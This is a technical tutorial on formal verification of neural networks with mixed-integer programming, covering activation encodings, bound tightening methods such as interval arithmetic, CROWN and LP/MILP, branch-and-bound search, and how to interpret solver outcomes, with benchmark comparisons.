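A max-pooling layer shrinks an image by keeping only the highest value in each small window. Suppose that the window contains the values v1 to vm, that each vi lies between li and ui, and that y is the highest of them. The encoding gives each value a binary variable di, which equals 1 for the value selected as the highest:

- y ≥ vi for every i
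- y ≤ vi + (1 − di)·(Ui − li) for every i, where Ui is the largest upper bound among the other values
- d1 + … + dm = 1

Exactly one of the binary variables equals 1. For the corresponding value vi, the first two lines give y = vi, and since y is also at least as large as every other value, it is the maximum. For each of the other values, the second line only requires y to be at most vi + Ui − li. This bound is at least Ui, because vi is at least li, so it doesn't exclude any possible maximum.

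Bounds often rule out some of the values as the maximum beforehand. In a window of four pixels with ranges 0 to 0.4, 0.2 to 0.6, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.9, the first can never be the highest because the fourth is always at least 0.5. The encoding therefore needs only three binary variables. The same constraints encode the highest rival score when one MILP covers several rival classes.

Many other activation functions also consist of straight pieces, and some are easy to build from ReLUs:

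- The leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number such as 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, equals 0.01·z + 0.99·ReLU(z).
- The hard tanh, which cuts off its input at −1 and 1, equals ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1.

*Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization* (2022) instead uses one binary variable per piece. These variables select the piece that contains z, and big-M constraints set y to the value of that piece's line at z.

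### Layers that are already linear

Several common layers need no binary variables, because their outputs are weighted sums with fixed weights:

- **Convolution** computes each output from a small patch of the image and uses the same weights for every patch. In the MILP, each output has its own linear equation, in which most coefficients are zero.
- **Average pooling** adds up the values in a window and divides by their number.
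- **Skip connections** add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one.
- **Batch normalisation** subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. During training, both depend on the other images in the batch. At evaluation time they are stored constants, so a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 turn z into (z − 3)/2, and the layer's final scaling and shift are constants too.

The ReLUs that follow a convolution still need encoding, and Fang and Serra caution that a convolutional network with a compact description can lead to a very large MILP. For example, the first layer of the small classifier that Tjeng and colleagues used in the test above has 16 filters of 4×4 weights, or 256 weights in all. It applies each filter at 196 positions in the image, which produces 3,136 of the network's 4,804 ReLUs.

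### Sigmoid, tanh and GELU

The sigmoid, tanh and GELU functions are curved, so no finite set of straight pieces reproduces them exactly. The sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU, is common in large generative models.

A sigmoid at the output of a network causes no difficulty if the property only bounds its value, because the sigmoid is strictly increasing and a bound on its output is equivalent to a bound on its input. For example, the output is at most 0.9 exactly when the input is at most ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

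One way to encode a sigmoid neuron inside the network is to approximate its curve with straight pieces. The function ReLU(z/4 + 0.5) − ReLU(z/4 − 0.5) is 0 up to z = −2, rises in a straight line to 1 at z = 2, and stays there. It never differs from the sigmoid by more than 0.12, so a MILP can encode the neuron as this function plus an error variable e between −0.12 and 0.12, using at most two binary variables.

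The result is sound because the enclosure contains the true output, but it is no longer complete. If the solver returns a false counterexample, the user can try again with more pieces, which reduces the error but adds binary variables.

Neurons differ in how much their errors affect the output, so giving them all the same number of pieces is wasteful. Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, find the smallest error achievable for each activation function with one piece, two pieces and so on. They then bound the error of the whole network by a weighted sum of the individual errors, and distribute a fixed total number of pieces to minimise that sum. On Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, in which each activation function is a separate curve learned in training, the method consistently gave narrower output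 ranges than an equal distribution of the same number of pieces, in roughly the same total time. These ranges are not quite proofs, because they measured the errors at 1,000 grid points per function and left out the correction for the gaps between them, which they had found to be negligible in the cases they checked by hand.

Alternatively, the solver can keep the curve and split the neuron's range. It encloses the curve on each part of the range between two straight lines, which move closer together as the parts get smaller. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, built this into α,β-CROWN. A ReLU becomes linear after one split at zero, but a sigmoid remains curved on both sides of any split, so the choice of splitting point matters more. Their method chooses splitting points in advance by minimising the area between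 the lines, and stores them in a table. The gain was greatest for strongly curved functions. On a network with four layers of 100 neurons that used the sine function, the share of properties verified rose from 4% to 60%.

Splitting can continue forever if the minimum margin is exactly zero, because the lines never quite meet. Whether any other algorithm could always settle such cases depends on a question in logic. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) covers networks with a set of activation functions that includes the sigmoid and tanh. It proves that exact verification of these networks is decidable if and only if an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that involves only addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. The logician Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether such an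 algorithm exists, and the question was still open in 2023. *Verisig* (2018) had already shown that verification of sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

Allowing a small error tolerance removes this obstacle. The problem is then NP-complete, like exact verification of ReLU networks, so an algorithm can solve it but may take exponential time. With a tolerance of 0.001, a verifier may not distinguish a minimum margin of 0.0005 from one of −0.0005. This loss of precision is minor for most applications, which are limited much more by running time.

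### Softmax and attention

Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, are harder to encode because of their attention layers. An attention layer computes scores that compare parts of its input, such as the words of a sentence, by multiplying numbers that all depend on that input. The softmax function turns these scores into weights, which the layer uses to average another set of input-dependent numbers. A MILP can multiply a variable by a constant but not by another variable, so these products are an obstacle, as is the softmax. Verifiers can leave out a softmax at the output, but not one inside the network, because later layers depend on its exact values.

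*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) bounds each product above and below by linear functions of its factors. Such bounds can be loose. If both factors range from 0 to 1 and both equal 0.5, their product is 0.25, but the best linear bounds allow anything from 0 to 0.5. Shi and colleagues tightened such bounds by splitting the factors' ranges, and applied the method to small transformers that classify images.

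An exact encoding is possible if the network replaces softmax with a piecewise-linear function such as sparsemax. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) studies transformers with this substitution. Attention still multiplies variables together, so the problem is a mixed-integer program with quadratic constraints, which some solvers can handle. Its solution is the nearest counterexample. The encoding does not apply to a transformer that has already been trained with softmax.

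*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) keeps the softmax and, given a range for each score, computes the exact minimum of any fixed weighted sum of the softmax outputs. When one score rises and the others stay fixed, that sum moves in one direction only, so it reaches its minimum with each score at the top or bottom of its range. The calculation treats the scores as independent, but in a real attention layer they all depend on the same input and may never reach those extremes together. The resulting bound is therefore sound but can be too low to prove a true property.

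## Computing bounds on each neuron before solving

The big-M constraints need a lower bound l and an upper bound u on every neuron's input, and computing these bounds can take longer than the search. In the fastest configuration that Tjeng and colleagues tested, computing the bounds took 98% of the running time.

Tight bounds can prove that a neuron's input keeps one sign over the whole region. The neuron then needs no binary variable, which halves the number of on/off combinations. If the bounds allow both signs, researchers call the neuron unstable, but tightening its bounds still shrinks the triangle of outputs that the LP relaxation allows. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) uses separate training penalties for wide bounds and unstable neurons.

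Adding a second layer to the two-neuron network shows how the methods differ. Let s = a1 + a2, and let the second layer contain the neurons ReLU(s − 3.5) and ReLU(s − 2.5). The true range of s is 0 to 2, so both neurons are always off. To prove this, a verifier needs an upper bound on s of at most 3.5 for the first neuron and 2.5 for the second.

### Interval arithmetic

The simplest method works forward through the network, one layer at a time. To get the upper bound of a weighted sum, it uses the highest value of each input with a positive weight and the lowest value of each input with a negative weight. To get the lower bound, it does the reverse. For example, if v1 and v2 both lie between 0 and 1, then 2·v1 − 3·v2 lies between −3 and 2. Computing the bounds for a whole layer takes only a few matrix operations.

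In the first layer these limits are exact if the region is a box, because each input can vary independently. Both neurons in the example have the range −2 to 2. In later layers the terms depend on the same inputs, and interval arithmetic does not account for this. Adding the two maximum outputs gives an upper bound of 4 on s, but s can never be 4 because a1 reaches 2 only at the corner (1, 1) and a2 only at (1, −1). With the bound of 4, s − 3.5 could be as high as 0.5, and both second-layer neurons remain unstable.

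The errors accumulate because each layer's bounds are computed from the overestimates of the layer before. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) found that interval bounds typically grow exponentially with depth. In a network with ten hidden layers, the interval bounds for the last layer were about a hundred times as large as those from the linear programs described below.

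### Bound propagation

Bound propagation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. The best-known version is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines:

- above, y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), the top edge of the triangle
- below, y ≥ α·z, with a slope α between 0 and 1

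To find an upper bound on a quantity, CROWN writes it as a weighted sum of neuron outputs. It replaces each output with a positive weight by its upper line and each output with a negative weight by its lower line. The result is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and CROWN repeats the step until only the network's inputs remain. The maximum of this linear function over a box is its value at the centre plus, for each input, the radius times the absolute value of the input's coefficient.

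In the example, adding the two upper lines limits s to 3, as the previous section showed, so ReLU(s − 3.5) is always off.

CROWN's lower bound on s, however, is looser than the one from interval arithmetic. CROWN sets the slope α of the lower line to 1 if u ≥ −l and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between that line and the ReLU. Here u = 2 and l = −2, so both slopes are 1 and the lower bound is 2·x1, which can be as low as −2. Interval arithmetic gives 0, the true minimum. A verifier can compute both bounds and keep the larger one.

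A program can also choose better slopes. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the program can adjust the slopes by gradient ascent and stop at any step. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) calls this version α-CROWN, and *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes how to run it on massively parallel hardware. In the example, if both slopes equal α, the lower bound on s is −2α, so lowering α from 1 to 0 raises the bound from −2 to 0.

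For a network with m layers of n neurons, the number of operations in CROWN grows in proportion to m²n³. Doubling the width therefore multiplies the running time by about eight, and doubling the depth multiplies it by about four. On a digit classifier with four layers of 1,024 neurons, Zhang and colleagues certified a robust radius in an average of 3.6 seconds per image on a single processor thread. This radius was 21% larger than the one from Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives the upper and lower lines the same slope.

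### One linear program per bound

A tighter method maximises and then minimises the neuron's input under the relaxed constraints of all earlier layers, which takes two LPs per neuron. It is known in the optimisation literature as optimisation-based bound tightening. For s, it gives an upper bound of 3, the same as CROWN's.

Given the same bounds on the earlier neurons, the LP's bounds are at least as tight as CROWN's, because the LP uses both lower edges of each triangle, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, while CROWN uses a single lower line. An LP can also include linear constraints that link the inputs, such as the balance of supply and demand in the power-grid study.

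The main drawback is the number of LPs. The small convolutional classifier from the previous section has 4,804 ReLUs and would need up to 9,608 LPs for each image, and *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* warns that the method scales badly to deep and large networks. However, *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) notes that each LP only has to include the layers before the neuron in question. The LPs for neurons in the same layer are also independent, so they can run in parallel.

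Plate and colleagues tested LP tightening on 1,080 networks with one to ten hidden layers. On average, it reduced the width of the bounds to 54% of that of interval bounds and raised the share of stable neurons by 5.5 percentage points. Solving time fell to 57% of the time with interval bounds on problems that the solver finished with both methods, but tightening helped it finish few additional problems within the five-minute limit. These were small networks with two inputs that approximated mathematical test functions, and the task was to minimise their output, so the figures are only a rough guide for classifiers.

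Rescaling a network can make the bounds on its neurons smaller without making them tighter. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's weights and bias by a positive number c, and dividing the next layer's weights on its output by c, leaves the network's function unchanged. Plate and colleagues chose these factors to shrink the weights, and in one ten-layer network the hidden layers' bounds became about as small as those from LP tightening, but the bounds on the network's output did not change. Rescaling only changes the scale of each neuron's values, so it cannot help prove that an unstable neuron keeps one sign, although smaller numbers may help the solver avoid rounding errors.

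### One small MILP per bound

If the verifier keeps the binary variables of the earlier layers, it gets the exact range of each neuron. The upper bound on s is then 2, which proves that ReLU(s − 2.5) is always off.

| Method | Upper bound on s | ReLU(s − 3.5) | ReLU(s − 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 4 | Unstable | Unstable |
| Bound propagation | 3 | Off | Unstable |
| Linear program | 3 | Off | Unstable |
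| MILP | 2 | Off | Off |

The tighter bound is useful even where a neuron stays unstable. For ReLU(s − 2.5), the height of the triangle at input zero falls from 0.94 with the interval bounds to 0.42 with the LP bounds.

In deep layers, a MILP for one bound can be almost as hard as the original problem, but the solver doesn't have to finish. While it maximises a neuron's input, it maintains a proved upper bound that falls during the search, and Tjeng and colleagues point out that this bound is valid whenever the search stops. (Cheng and colleagues had asserted the opposite.) If the solver had only brought the upper bound on s down to 2.4, that would still prove that ReLU(s − 2.5) is off. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* uses this to put a time limit on each MILP.

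*Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues, 2023) compared LP and MILP bounds on 96 digit classifiers, allowing up to an hour for each bound. The LP bounds were usually close to the exact ones and took much less time. The gap between the bounds grew with depth, and in the worst case, on a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, an LP bound was twice the exact value.

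They then used each set of bounds to solve verification problems with a radius of 0.18 and a one-hour limit. The solver finished the most problems with exact bounds. But LP bounds did better overall at getting within 1% of the optimum, even though excluding the time spent computing bounds from the hour favoured exact bounds. On shallow networks, a very crude method with a single bound for each layer worked about as well as either. Exact bounds had a clear advantage only on the deepest networks. Badilla and colleagues therefore suggest crude bounds for the first layers, LPs for the middle ones and MILPs for the last.

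A verifier can also compromise between an LP and a full MILP. It can keep only some of the binary variables, or include only the last few layers before the neuron and treat the outputs of the layer before those as independent. Interval arithmetic is the extreme case, with only one layer included. A relaxation that handles each neuron separately misses how neurons vary together, which is why the LP bound on s is 3 instead of 2, but handling all neurons jointly is slow. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes selecting a small subset of neurons and computing joint bounds only for those.

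### Progressive tightening

Most neurons don't need the expensive methods. Tjeng and colleagues therefore apply the methods to each neuron in order of cost and stop as soon as its sign is certain:

```
l = −∞,  u = +∞
for each method, from cheapest to most expensive:
    u = the smaller of u and the method's upper bound
    if u ≤ 0:  stop (the neuron is always off)
    l = the larger of l and the method's lower bound
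    if l ≥ 0:  stop (the neuron is always on)
if no method stopped the loop:
    the neuron is unstable; add a binary variable and use l and u
```

Their verifier uses interval arithmetic followed by LPs. For ReLU(s − 3.5), interval arithmetic bounds the input between −3.5 and 0.5, so the neuron could be active or inactive. The first LP lowers the upper bound to −0.5, which shows that the neuron is always inactive, so the verifier skips the second LP. A neuron ReLU(s + 1) would need no LP because the interval lower bound of 1 shows that it is always active.

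Stopping early does not weaken the encoding, because the equations for a neuron that is always off or always on do not involve l or u. Similarly, for max-pooling, the verifier stops refining a value's bounds once they show that the value cannot be the highest in its window.

Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of three techniques by switching them off one at a time. They used the small convolutional digit classifier mentioned above, a radius of 0.1 and eight processor cores. The parts explored are those that branch and bound creates. The last row is the previous section's comparison with a symmetric M.

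| Technique removed | Computing bounds | Main search | Total | Mean parts explored | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 1.91 | 0% |
| Progressive tightening | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 1.91 | 0% |
| Restricted input region | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 650 | 0.47% |
| Separate l and u | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 1,279 | 3% |

Without progressive tightening, the verifier solved LPs for every neuron from the start and took twice as long. The search still explored the same number of subproblems, so skipping the unnecessary LPs had not made the bounds worse.

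In the third row, the verifier computed its bounds once for all possible images instead of for the small region around each one. It could reuse them for every image, which explains the short time for computing bounds. The table leaves out the initial calculation of 3,593 seconds, which adds less than half a second per image when spread over the 10,000 test images. The search slowed down much more, because few neurons keep one sign over so large a region. With the small region around each image, an average of only 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs were unstable, and the solver did not have to branch for more than 95% of the images.

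### Unstable neurons that need no binary variable

Some neurons don't need a binary variable even though their sign is uncertain. Suppose the problem is to minimise 1.2 + a1 − a2. Since a1 has a positive coefficient, the solver makes it as small as the constraints a1 ≥ 0 and a1 ≥ z1 allow, which is ReLU(z1). The relaxation of this neuron is therefore exact, and the MILP can omit the binary variable d1 and both upper limits on a1.

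The coefficient of a2 is negative, so the solver makes a2 as large as possible. Only the upper limits on a2 and the variable d2 keep it at its true value. The MILP therefore has one binary variable instead of two. Its minimum is −0.8, at the corner (1, −1).

This sign rule applies to the last layer of ReLUs, whose outputs go directly into the objective. For the original margin, 2.5 − a1 − a2, the rule removes neither binary variable because both coefficients are negative.

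Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, build an encoding on this rule. They write ReLU(z) as (z + |z|)/2 and replace |z| with p + q, where z = p − q and neither p nor q is negative. If both were positive, lowering them by the same amount would leave z unchanged and reduce p + q. So when p + q has a positive coefficient in a minimisation, one of them must be zero at the optimum, and p + q equals |z| without a binary variable.

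A verifier that computes both a lower and an upper bound needs exactly half as many binary variables for the last layer, because each unstable neuron there needs a binary variable in only one of the two problems. Minimising s = a1 + a2 needs none and maximising it needs two, for a total of two instead of four. The worst-case total work is smallest when there are equally many positive and negative weights. With ten of each there are 2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰ = 2,048 combinations, compared with more than a million if all twenty have the same sign. Xu and colleagues say they have no experimental evidence yet that networks with balanced signs are easier to verify.

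Neurons in earlier layers appear in the constraints of later neurons, so the objective does not simply push them in one direction. Xu and colleagues claim that these layers need at least one binary variable per unstable neuron unless verification gives up completeness or P = NP (which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve). This seems too strong. If no weight after the first layer and no coefficient in the objective is negative, lowering a neuron's output can never raise the objective, so the minimisation needs no binary variables in any layer. Also, a search with half as many binary variables would still be exponential, which is compatible with P ≠ NP.

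### Treating each layer as the last

The sign rule is more useful when the verifier computes bounds layer by layer, because it then treats each layer in turn as the last one. To bound a neuron in layer five, the verifier solves a problem that ends at that layer, so the neurons in layer four appear directly in the objective. Xu and colleagues' verifier, LayerABS, uses the rule in each of these small problems. Tighter bounds in one layer then determine the signs of more neurons in the next.

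LayerABS works in three stages and moves on only if the property is still undecided:

1. It computes bounds for the whole network with DeepPoly, a bound propagation method similar to CROWN, and uses no binary variables.
2. It encodes the last two layers exactly and keeps the linear bounds for the earlier ones.
3. It encodes every layer exactly.

Xu and colleagues tested it on six fully connected digit classifiers, with 100 correctly classified images for each and radii between 0.015 and 0.019. They used a 16-core AMD Ryzen 9 7950X processor with 128 GB of memory, the solver Gurobi 11, and a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. The comparison included MIPVerify, the program by Tjeng and colleagues; Marabou, which searches through neuron states by logical reasoning; and β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound method behind α,β-CROWN, which ran on an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics processor. Each cell gives the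 number of timeouts and the mean time per image, including timeouts.

| Layers × neurons | LayerABS | MIPVerify | Marabou | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 50 | 13, 396 s | 20, 600 s | 48, 1,004 s | 53, 1,047 s |
| 5 × 80 | 17, 449 s | 30, 807 s | 54, 1,159 s | 51, 1,046 s |
| 6 × 100 | 17, 440 s | 34, 925 s | 58, 1,214 s | 49, 990 s |
| 9 × 100 | 16, 459 s | 33, 964 s | 69, 1,385 s | 55, 1,111 s |
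| 10 × 80 | 10, 282 s | 23, 675 s | 55, 1,103 s | 42, 845 s |
| 9 × 200 | 25, 777 s | 47, 1,199 s | 60, 1,203 s | 41, 830 s |

Most of the advantage over MIPVerify comes from the stages, not the sign rule. On the 9 × 100 network, LayerABS with the standard encoding already averaged 472 seconds, and the sign rule reduced this to 459. Across the six networks, the rule saved 3% to 9% of the total time, or 7% to 27% excluding timeouts and images that the first stage settled. The second stage contributed the most. On the 6 × 100 network, the first stage proved the property for 32 images, the second proved it for another 49, and the third settled only two more.

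Xu and colleagues also tested the encoding alone, without the faster first stages, on these networks and four others, two from VNN-COMP and two that classify the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10. The encoding reduced the mean time on solved images by 10% to 34% compared with a standard MILP. On seven hard cases with a limit of 20,000 seconds, it was faster every time, in one case taking 5,865 seconds instead of 15,168. The gain may be limited partly because the relaxation of the affected neurons was already exact, so a solver seldom has to branch on them. The formulas for both encodings use a symmetric constant M, so the test doesn't show how much the rule would add to an encoding with separate l and u, which made a large difference for Tjeng and colleagues.

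The figures for β-CROWN need careful interpretation. Its mean time is close to 2,000 seconds multiplied by its share of timeouts, so it settled the remaining images almost immediately. It reported no counterexamples on any of the six networks, while LayerABS found 12 on the smallest. Verifiers often run a gradient attack first to find counterexamples, but β-CROWN probably ran without one here. The networks are also small, with at most 1,800 hidden neurons, which suits a MILP solver.

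### Updating the bounds during the search

Bounds computed at the start may be looser than necessary once branching begins, because fixing a neuron as on or off rules out part of the region and may shrink the other neurons' ranges. Verifiers that run on graphics processors have usually kept the initial bounds, because recomputing them for every neuron in every part of the search takes too long.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) updates the bounds quickly. Bound propagation has already expressed each neuron's bounds as linear formulas in the inputs, and each branching decision adds a linear constraint on the inputs. The simpler version of the method uses that constraint to shrink the box of inputs, then evaluates the old formulas on the smaller box. Suppose x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, and the search switches off a neuron whose input is x1 + x2 + 1. Then x1 + x2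 is at most −1, and since neither input can be below −1, neither can be above 0. The box shrinks to a quarter of its original size. On a network with about 6,000 hidden neurons, updating the bounds takes 0.3 seconds for each part of the search, compared with 10 seconds for a full recalculation.

The more precise version optimises each formula over the box with the new constraint included. With a single constraint, this is equivalent to filling a knapsack with items that can be cut into pieces, which is solved by sorting the items by value per unit of weight and taking the best first. With several constraints, the method adjusts for one at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, while Gurobi, even when limited to ten iterations, needed 2.47 seconds for bounds of similar accuracy. On some problems the updated bounds reduced the number of parts in the search by 96%. The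 method is now part of α,β-CROWN.

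## Running branch and bound and reading its answer

Once every neuron has its bounds, the encoding is complete and the search can start. Branch and bound keeps a list of parts of the problem. Each part fixes some neurons as on or off and leaves the rest open. For a robustness question, the procedure is:

```
put one part on the list, with no neuron fixed
while the list is not empty:
    take a part off the list and solve its LP relaxation
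    if the LP has no solution, or its minimum is positive:
        discard the part
    otherwise:
        run the real network on the input that the LP found
        if the true margin is zero or negative:
            stop: this input is a counterexample
        choose an unstable neuron and put two parts on the list,
            one with the neuron off and one with it on
stop: the property holds
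```

When a part has no unstable neurons left, its relaxation is exact, so the solver either discards the part or has found a counterexample. The search therefore always ends, but with n unstable neurons it may examine up to 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 parts.

A general-purpose MILP solver is given only constraints and cannot run the network. It finds feasible solutions when a relaxed solution has whole-number values for the integer variables, or through its own heuristics. Specialised verifiers also test candidate inputs on the real network, because this takes far less time than solving an LP and can end the search early.

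### The tree for the two-neuron network

The parts form a tree, and each part is a node. On the two-neuron network with margin 2.5 − a1 − a2, the search visits five nodes:

| Node | Neurons fixed | Relaxed minimum | Reached at | True margin there | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | −0.5 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | Split on neuron 1 |
| 2 | 1 off | 0.5 | (1, −1) | 0.5 | Discard |
| 3 | 1 on | −0.5 | (1, 1) | 0.5 | Split on neuron 2 |
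| 4 | 1 on, 2 off | 0.5 | (1, 1) | 0.5 | Discard |
| 5 | 1 on, 2 on | 0.5 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | Discard |

In node 2, a1 is zero and a2 is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5 and neuron 2 needs no split. In node 3, a1 is exact, but the relaxation still allows a2 to be 1 instead of 0 at the corner (1, 1), so the bound is no better than at the root. Recomputing the range of neuron 2 would not help, because x1 − x2 still runs from −2 to 2 when neuron 1 is on. Splitting on neuron 2 removes the error and leaves the list empty, which proves the property.

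Branch and bound solved five LPs here, one more than the four cases in the first section's table, so it saves no work on a network this small. It saves work by discarding nodes that cover several cases, such as the second node, which eliminated two. In a network with thirty unstable neurons, discarding a node after two splits eliminates 268 million cases.

If the correct class scores 1.8 instead of 2.5, the root's relaxed minimum is −1.2, again at (1, 0). The real network's margin there is 1.8 − 1 − 1 = −0.2, so (1, 0) is a counterexample and the search stops at the root. Without the test on the real network, the solver would have had to split the root. In the part with neuron 1 off, the relaxed solution is (1, −1) with d2 = 1. This solution matches the real network and also has a margin of −0.2.

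### What each outcome proves

Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes* lists seventeen codes for the state of a run. The conclusion to draw from a code depends on how the user has written the problem. The user can minimise the margin, as above, or make misclassification a constraint, here a1 + a2 ≥ 2.5, and have the solver search for an input that satisfies it. On the two-neuron network, the second form has the same tree, except that nodes 2, 4 and 5 are infeasible instead of having a minimum of 0.5.

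| Outcome | When minimising the margin | With misclassification as a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasible | The encoding contains a mistake | The property holds |
| Optimal | The property holds if the minimum is positive and fails otherwise | The property fails |
| Proved bound above zero | The property holds | Does not arise |
| Feasible point found | The property fails if the point's margin is zero or negative | The property fails |
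| Time limit | Undecided, unless the bound or a point already settles the sign | Undecided, unless the solver has found a point |

The original input always satisfies the network's constraints, so a margin problem can never truly be infeasible. In the second form, a mistake that makes the constraints contradict each other looks exactly like a proof. A simple precaution is to solve the problem once without the misclassification constraint and make sure that it has a solution. (A later section covers rounding errors and other ways in which an answer can be wrong.)

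Sometimes Gurobi reports only that a model is "either infeasible or unbounded". Setting the parameter DualReductions to 0 and solving again gives a more definite answer. A NUMERIC status means that the solver stopped because of numerical difficulties, so the status alone does not support any conclusion.

Only an optimal solution gives the exact minimum margin and the input that attains it. A feasible point with a negative margin is a counterexample, but other counterexamples may be closer to the original input or have a lower margin.

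After a timeout, the lower bound is the lowest bound of any part still on the list, so it can stay the same even as the search makes progress. If the search on the two-neuron network stopped after node 3, the solver would have dealt with half of the on/off combinations, but the bound would still be −0.5. The user could conclude only that the minimum margin lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

### Stopping once the sign is known

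Finding the exact minimum can take much longer than finding its sign. If the correct class scored 3.2 in the example, the root's bound would be 0.2, so one LP would prove the property. Finding the true minimum of 1.2 would take all five LPs.

Gurobi's *Parameter Reference* describes two settings for stopping early. BestBdStop ends the run when the proved bound reaches a given value, and BestObjStop ends it when the solver finds a solution at least as good as a given value. Both produce the status USER_OBJ_LIMIT, so the user has to read the bound and the best solution to tell a proof from a counterexample. A third setting, Cutoff, has its own status, which means that the minimum is worse than the cutoff. If the solver is minimising a margin and the cutoff is 0, this status proves robustness.

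Gurobi recommends a small tolerance in both stopping values, because rounding can otherwise keep the solver running after it has reached its target. In verification, this tolerance must not push the target for the bound to zero or below. Values such as 0.001 for the bound and −0.001 for the margin leave room on both sides of zero. If the true minimum lies between them, the solver continues to the optimum.

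Gurobi's *Parameter Groups* warns that the solver may run well past a time limit before checking it, so anyone comparing verifiers should record the actual running times.

### Starting from an attack

Verifiers usually run an attack first, because finding a counterexample makes the search unnecessary. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain that α,β-CROWN runs an attack, then bound propagation without branching, and uses branch and bound only if neither settles the property. In their tests on six image classifiers, the standard version settled 617 properties, 411 of them with proofs that needed branching.

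A failed attack is less useful because it helps only a solver computing the exact minimum. The attack supplies an input with a low but positive margin, say 0.5, and that solver can then discard every part whose lower bound is at least 0.5. A solver that has to determine only the sign of the minimum already discards every part with a positive lower bound, so the attack's result doesn't reduce its work.

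Attacks help more when the goal is to find the minimum adversarial distortion, because without a bound on that distortion, the search may have to cover every possible image. In *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2021) run PGD first and measure the distance from the original input to the counterexample it finds. The nearest counterexample is at most that far away, so the MILP can exclude everything beyond that distance, if the attack and the MILP use the same norm and cover the same kind of mistake.

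Suppose the inputs of the two-neuron network may range from −5 to 5 and an attack finds a counterexample at distance 1.5. Each neuron's range then shrinks from ±10 to ±3, and the big-M constants shrink with it. In a small example by Zhu and colleagues, limiting the search to the attack's distance also leaves only one of three hidden neurons unstable.

The tool Agrify was up to 69 times faster than three other complete verifiers, including MIPVerify, and its speedup was largest on networks trained to resist attacks. By default, it checks only the class with the second-highest score, so it reports the distance to the nearest input that the network assigns to that class, and a counterexample in another class may be closer.

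### Choosing the neuron to split

Splitting on a neuron that barely affects the relaxed minimum produces two subproblems, each as hard as the original. *Learning to Split* (2025) illustrates this on a toy network. Switching one neuron off immediately contradicts the requirement for a counterexample, so the verifier discards that half of the tree. Splitting on a different neuron only adds the constraint x1 ≤ x2 to one half and x1 ≥ x2 to the other, so the verifier has to keep branching.

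The most thorough rule, strong branching, tries out a split on each candidate, computes the new bounds and picks the neuron that improves them most. This takes too long for thousands of neurons, so verifiers approximate it:

- BaBSR estimates with a cheap formula how much each split would improve the bound, and takes the neuron with the highest score.
- Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses those scores to draw up a shortlist, then carries out a trial split on each neuron in it. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), α,β-CROWN uses a version with a small shortlist by default.

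Another approach chooses which neuron to split by measuring the relaxation's error at each one. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives an example in which neuron A has an input range of −2 to 18 and neuron B a range of −4 to 4. A rule based on the width of the range would split on A, but at the relaxed solution the upper line lies 1.0 above A's true output and 2.0 above B's, so B contributes more to the false counterexample. In the two-neuron network, both gaps are 0.5 at the root and the network is symmetric, so splitting on either neuron gives the same tree size.

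Davis and colleagues look two splits ahead instead of one, but only near the top of the tree, where a poor choice affects everything below it. In Marabou, they count the neurons that become stable in each half of a trial split and combine the two counts, a and b, into the score ab/(a + b + 1). A split that stabilises five neurons in each half scores 2.3, while one that stabilises nine in one half and one in the other scores 0.8.

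Adding this to BaBSR raised the number of solved problems from 30 to 47 out of 235 on a benchmark of large input regions, but made little difference on several digit classifiers. The trial splits take time. They slowed an easy problem from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, though they sped up a hard one from 538 to 66 seconds. In α,β-CROWN, which already looks one split ahead, the method solved only two more problems, but it was 15% to 24% faster on average on problems that needed branching.

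The order in which the solver visits the two halves matters much less. Gurobi's BranchDir setting controls this order, but according to the documentation, changing it rarely produces a significant benefit. When only the sign is in question, the order can save time only if there is a counterexample to find, because the solver has to discard every part if the property is true.

### Running many inputs

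Each test image is a separate problem, so a user with many processors can run many images at the same time. Tjeng and colleagues needed about ten hours on eight cores for all 10,000 digit images on each of two networks.

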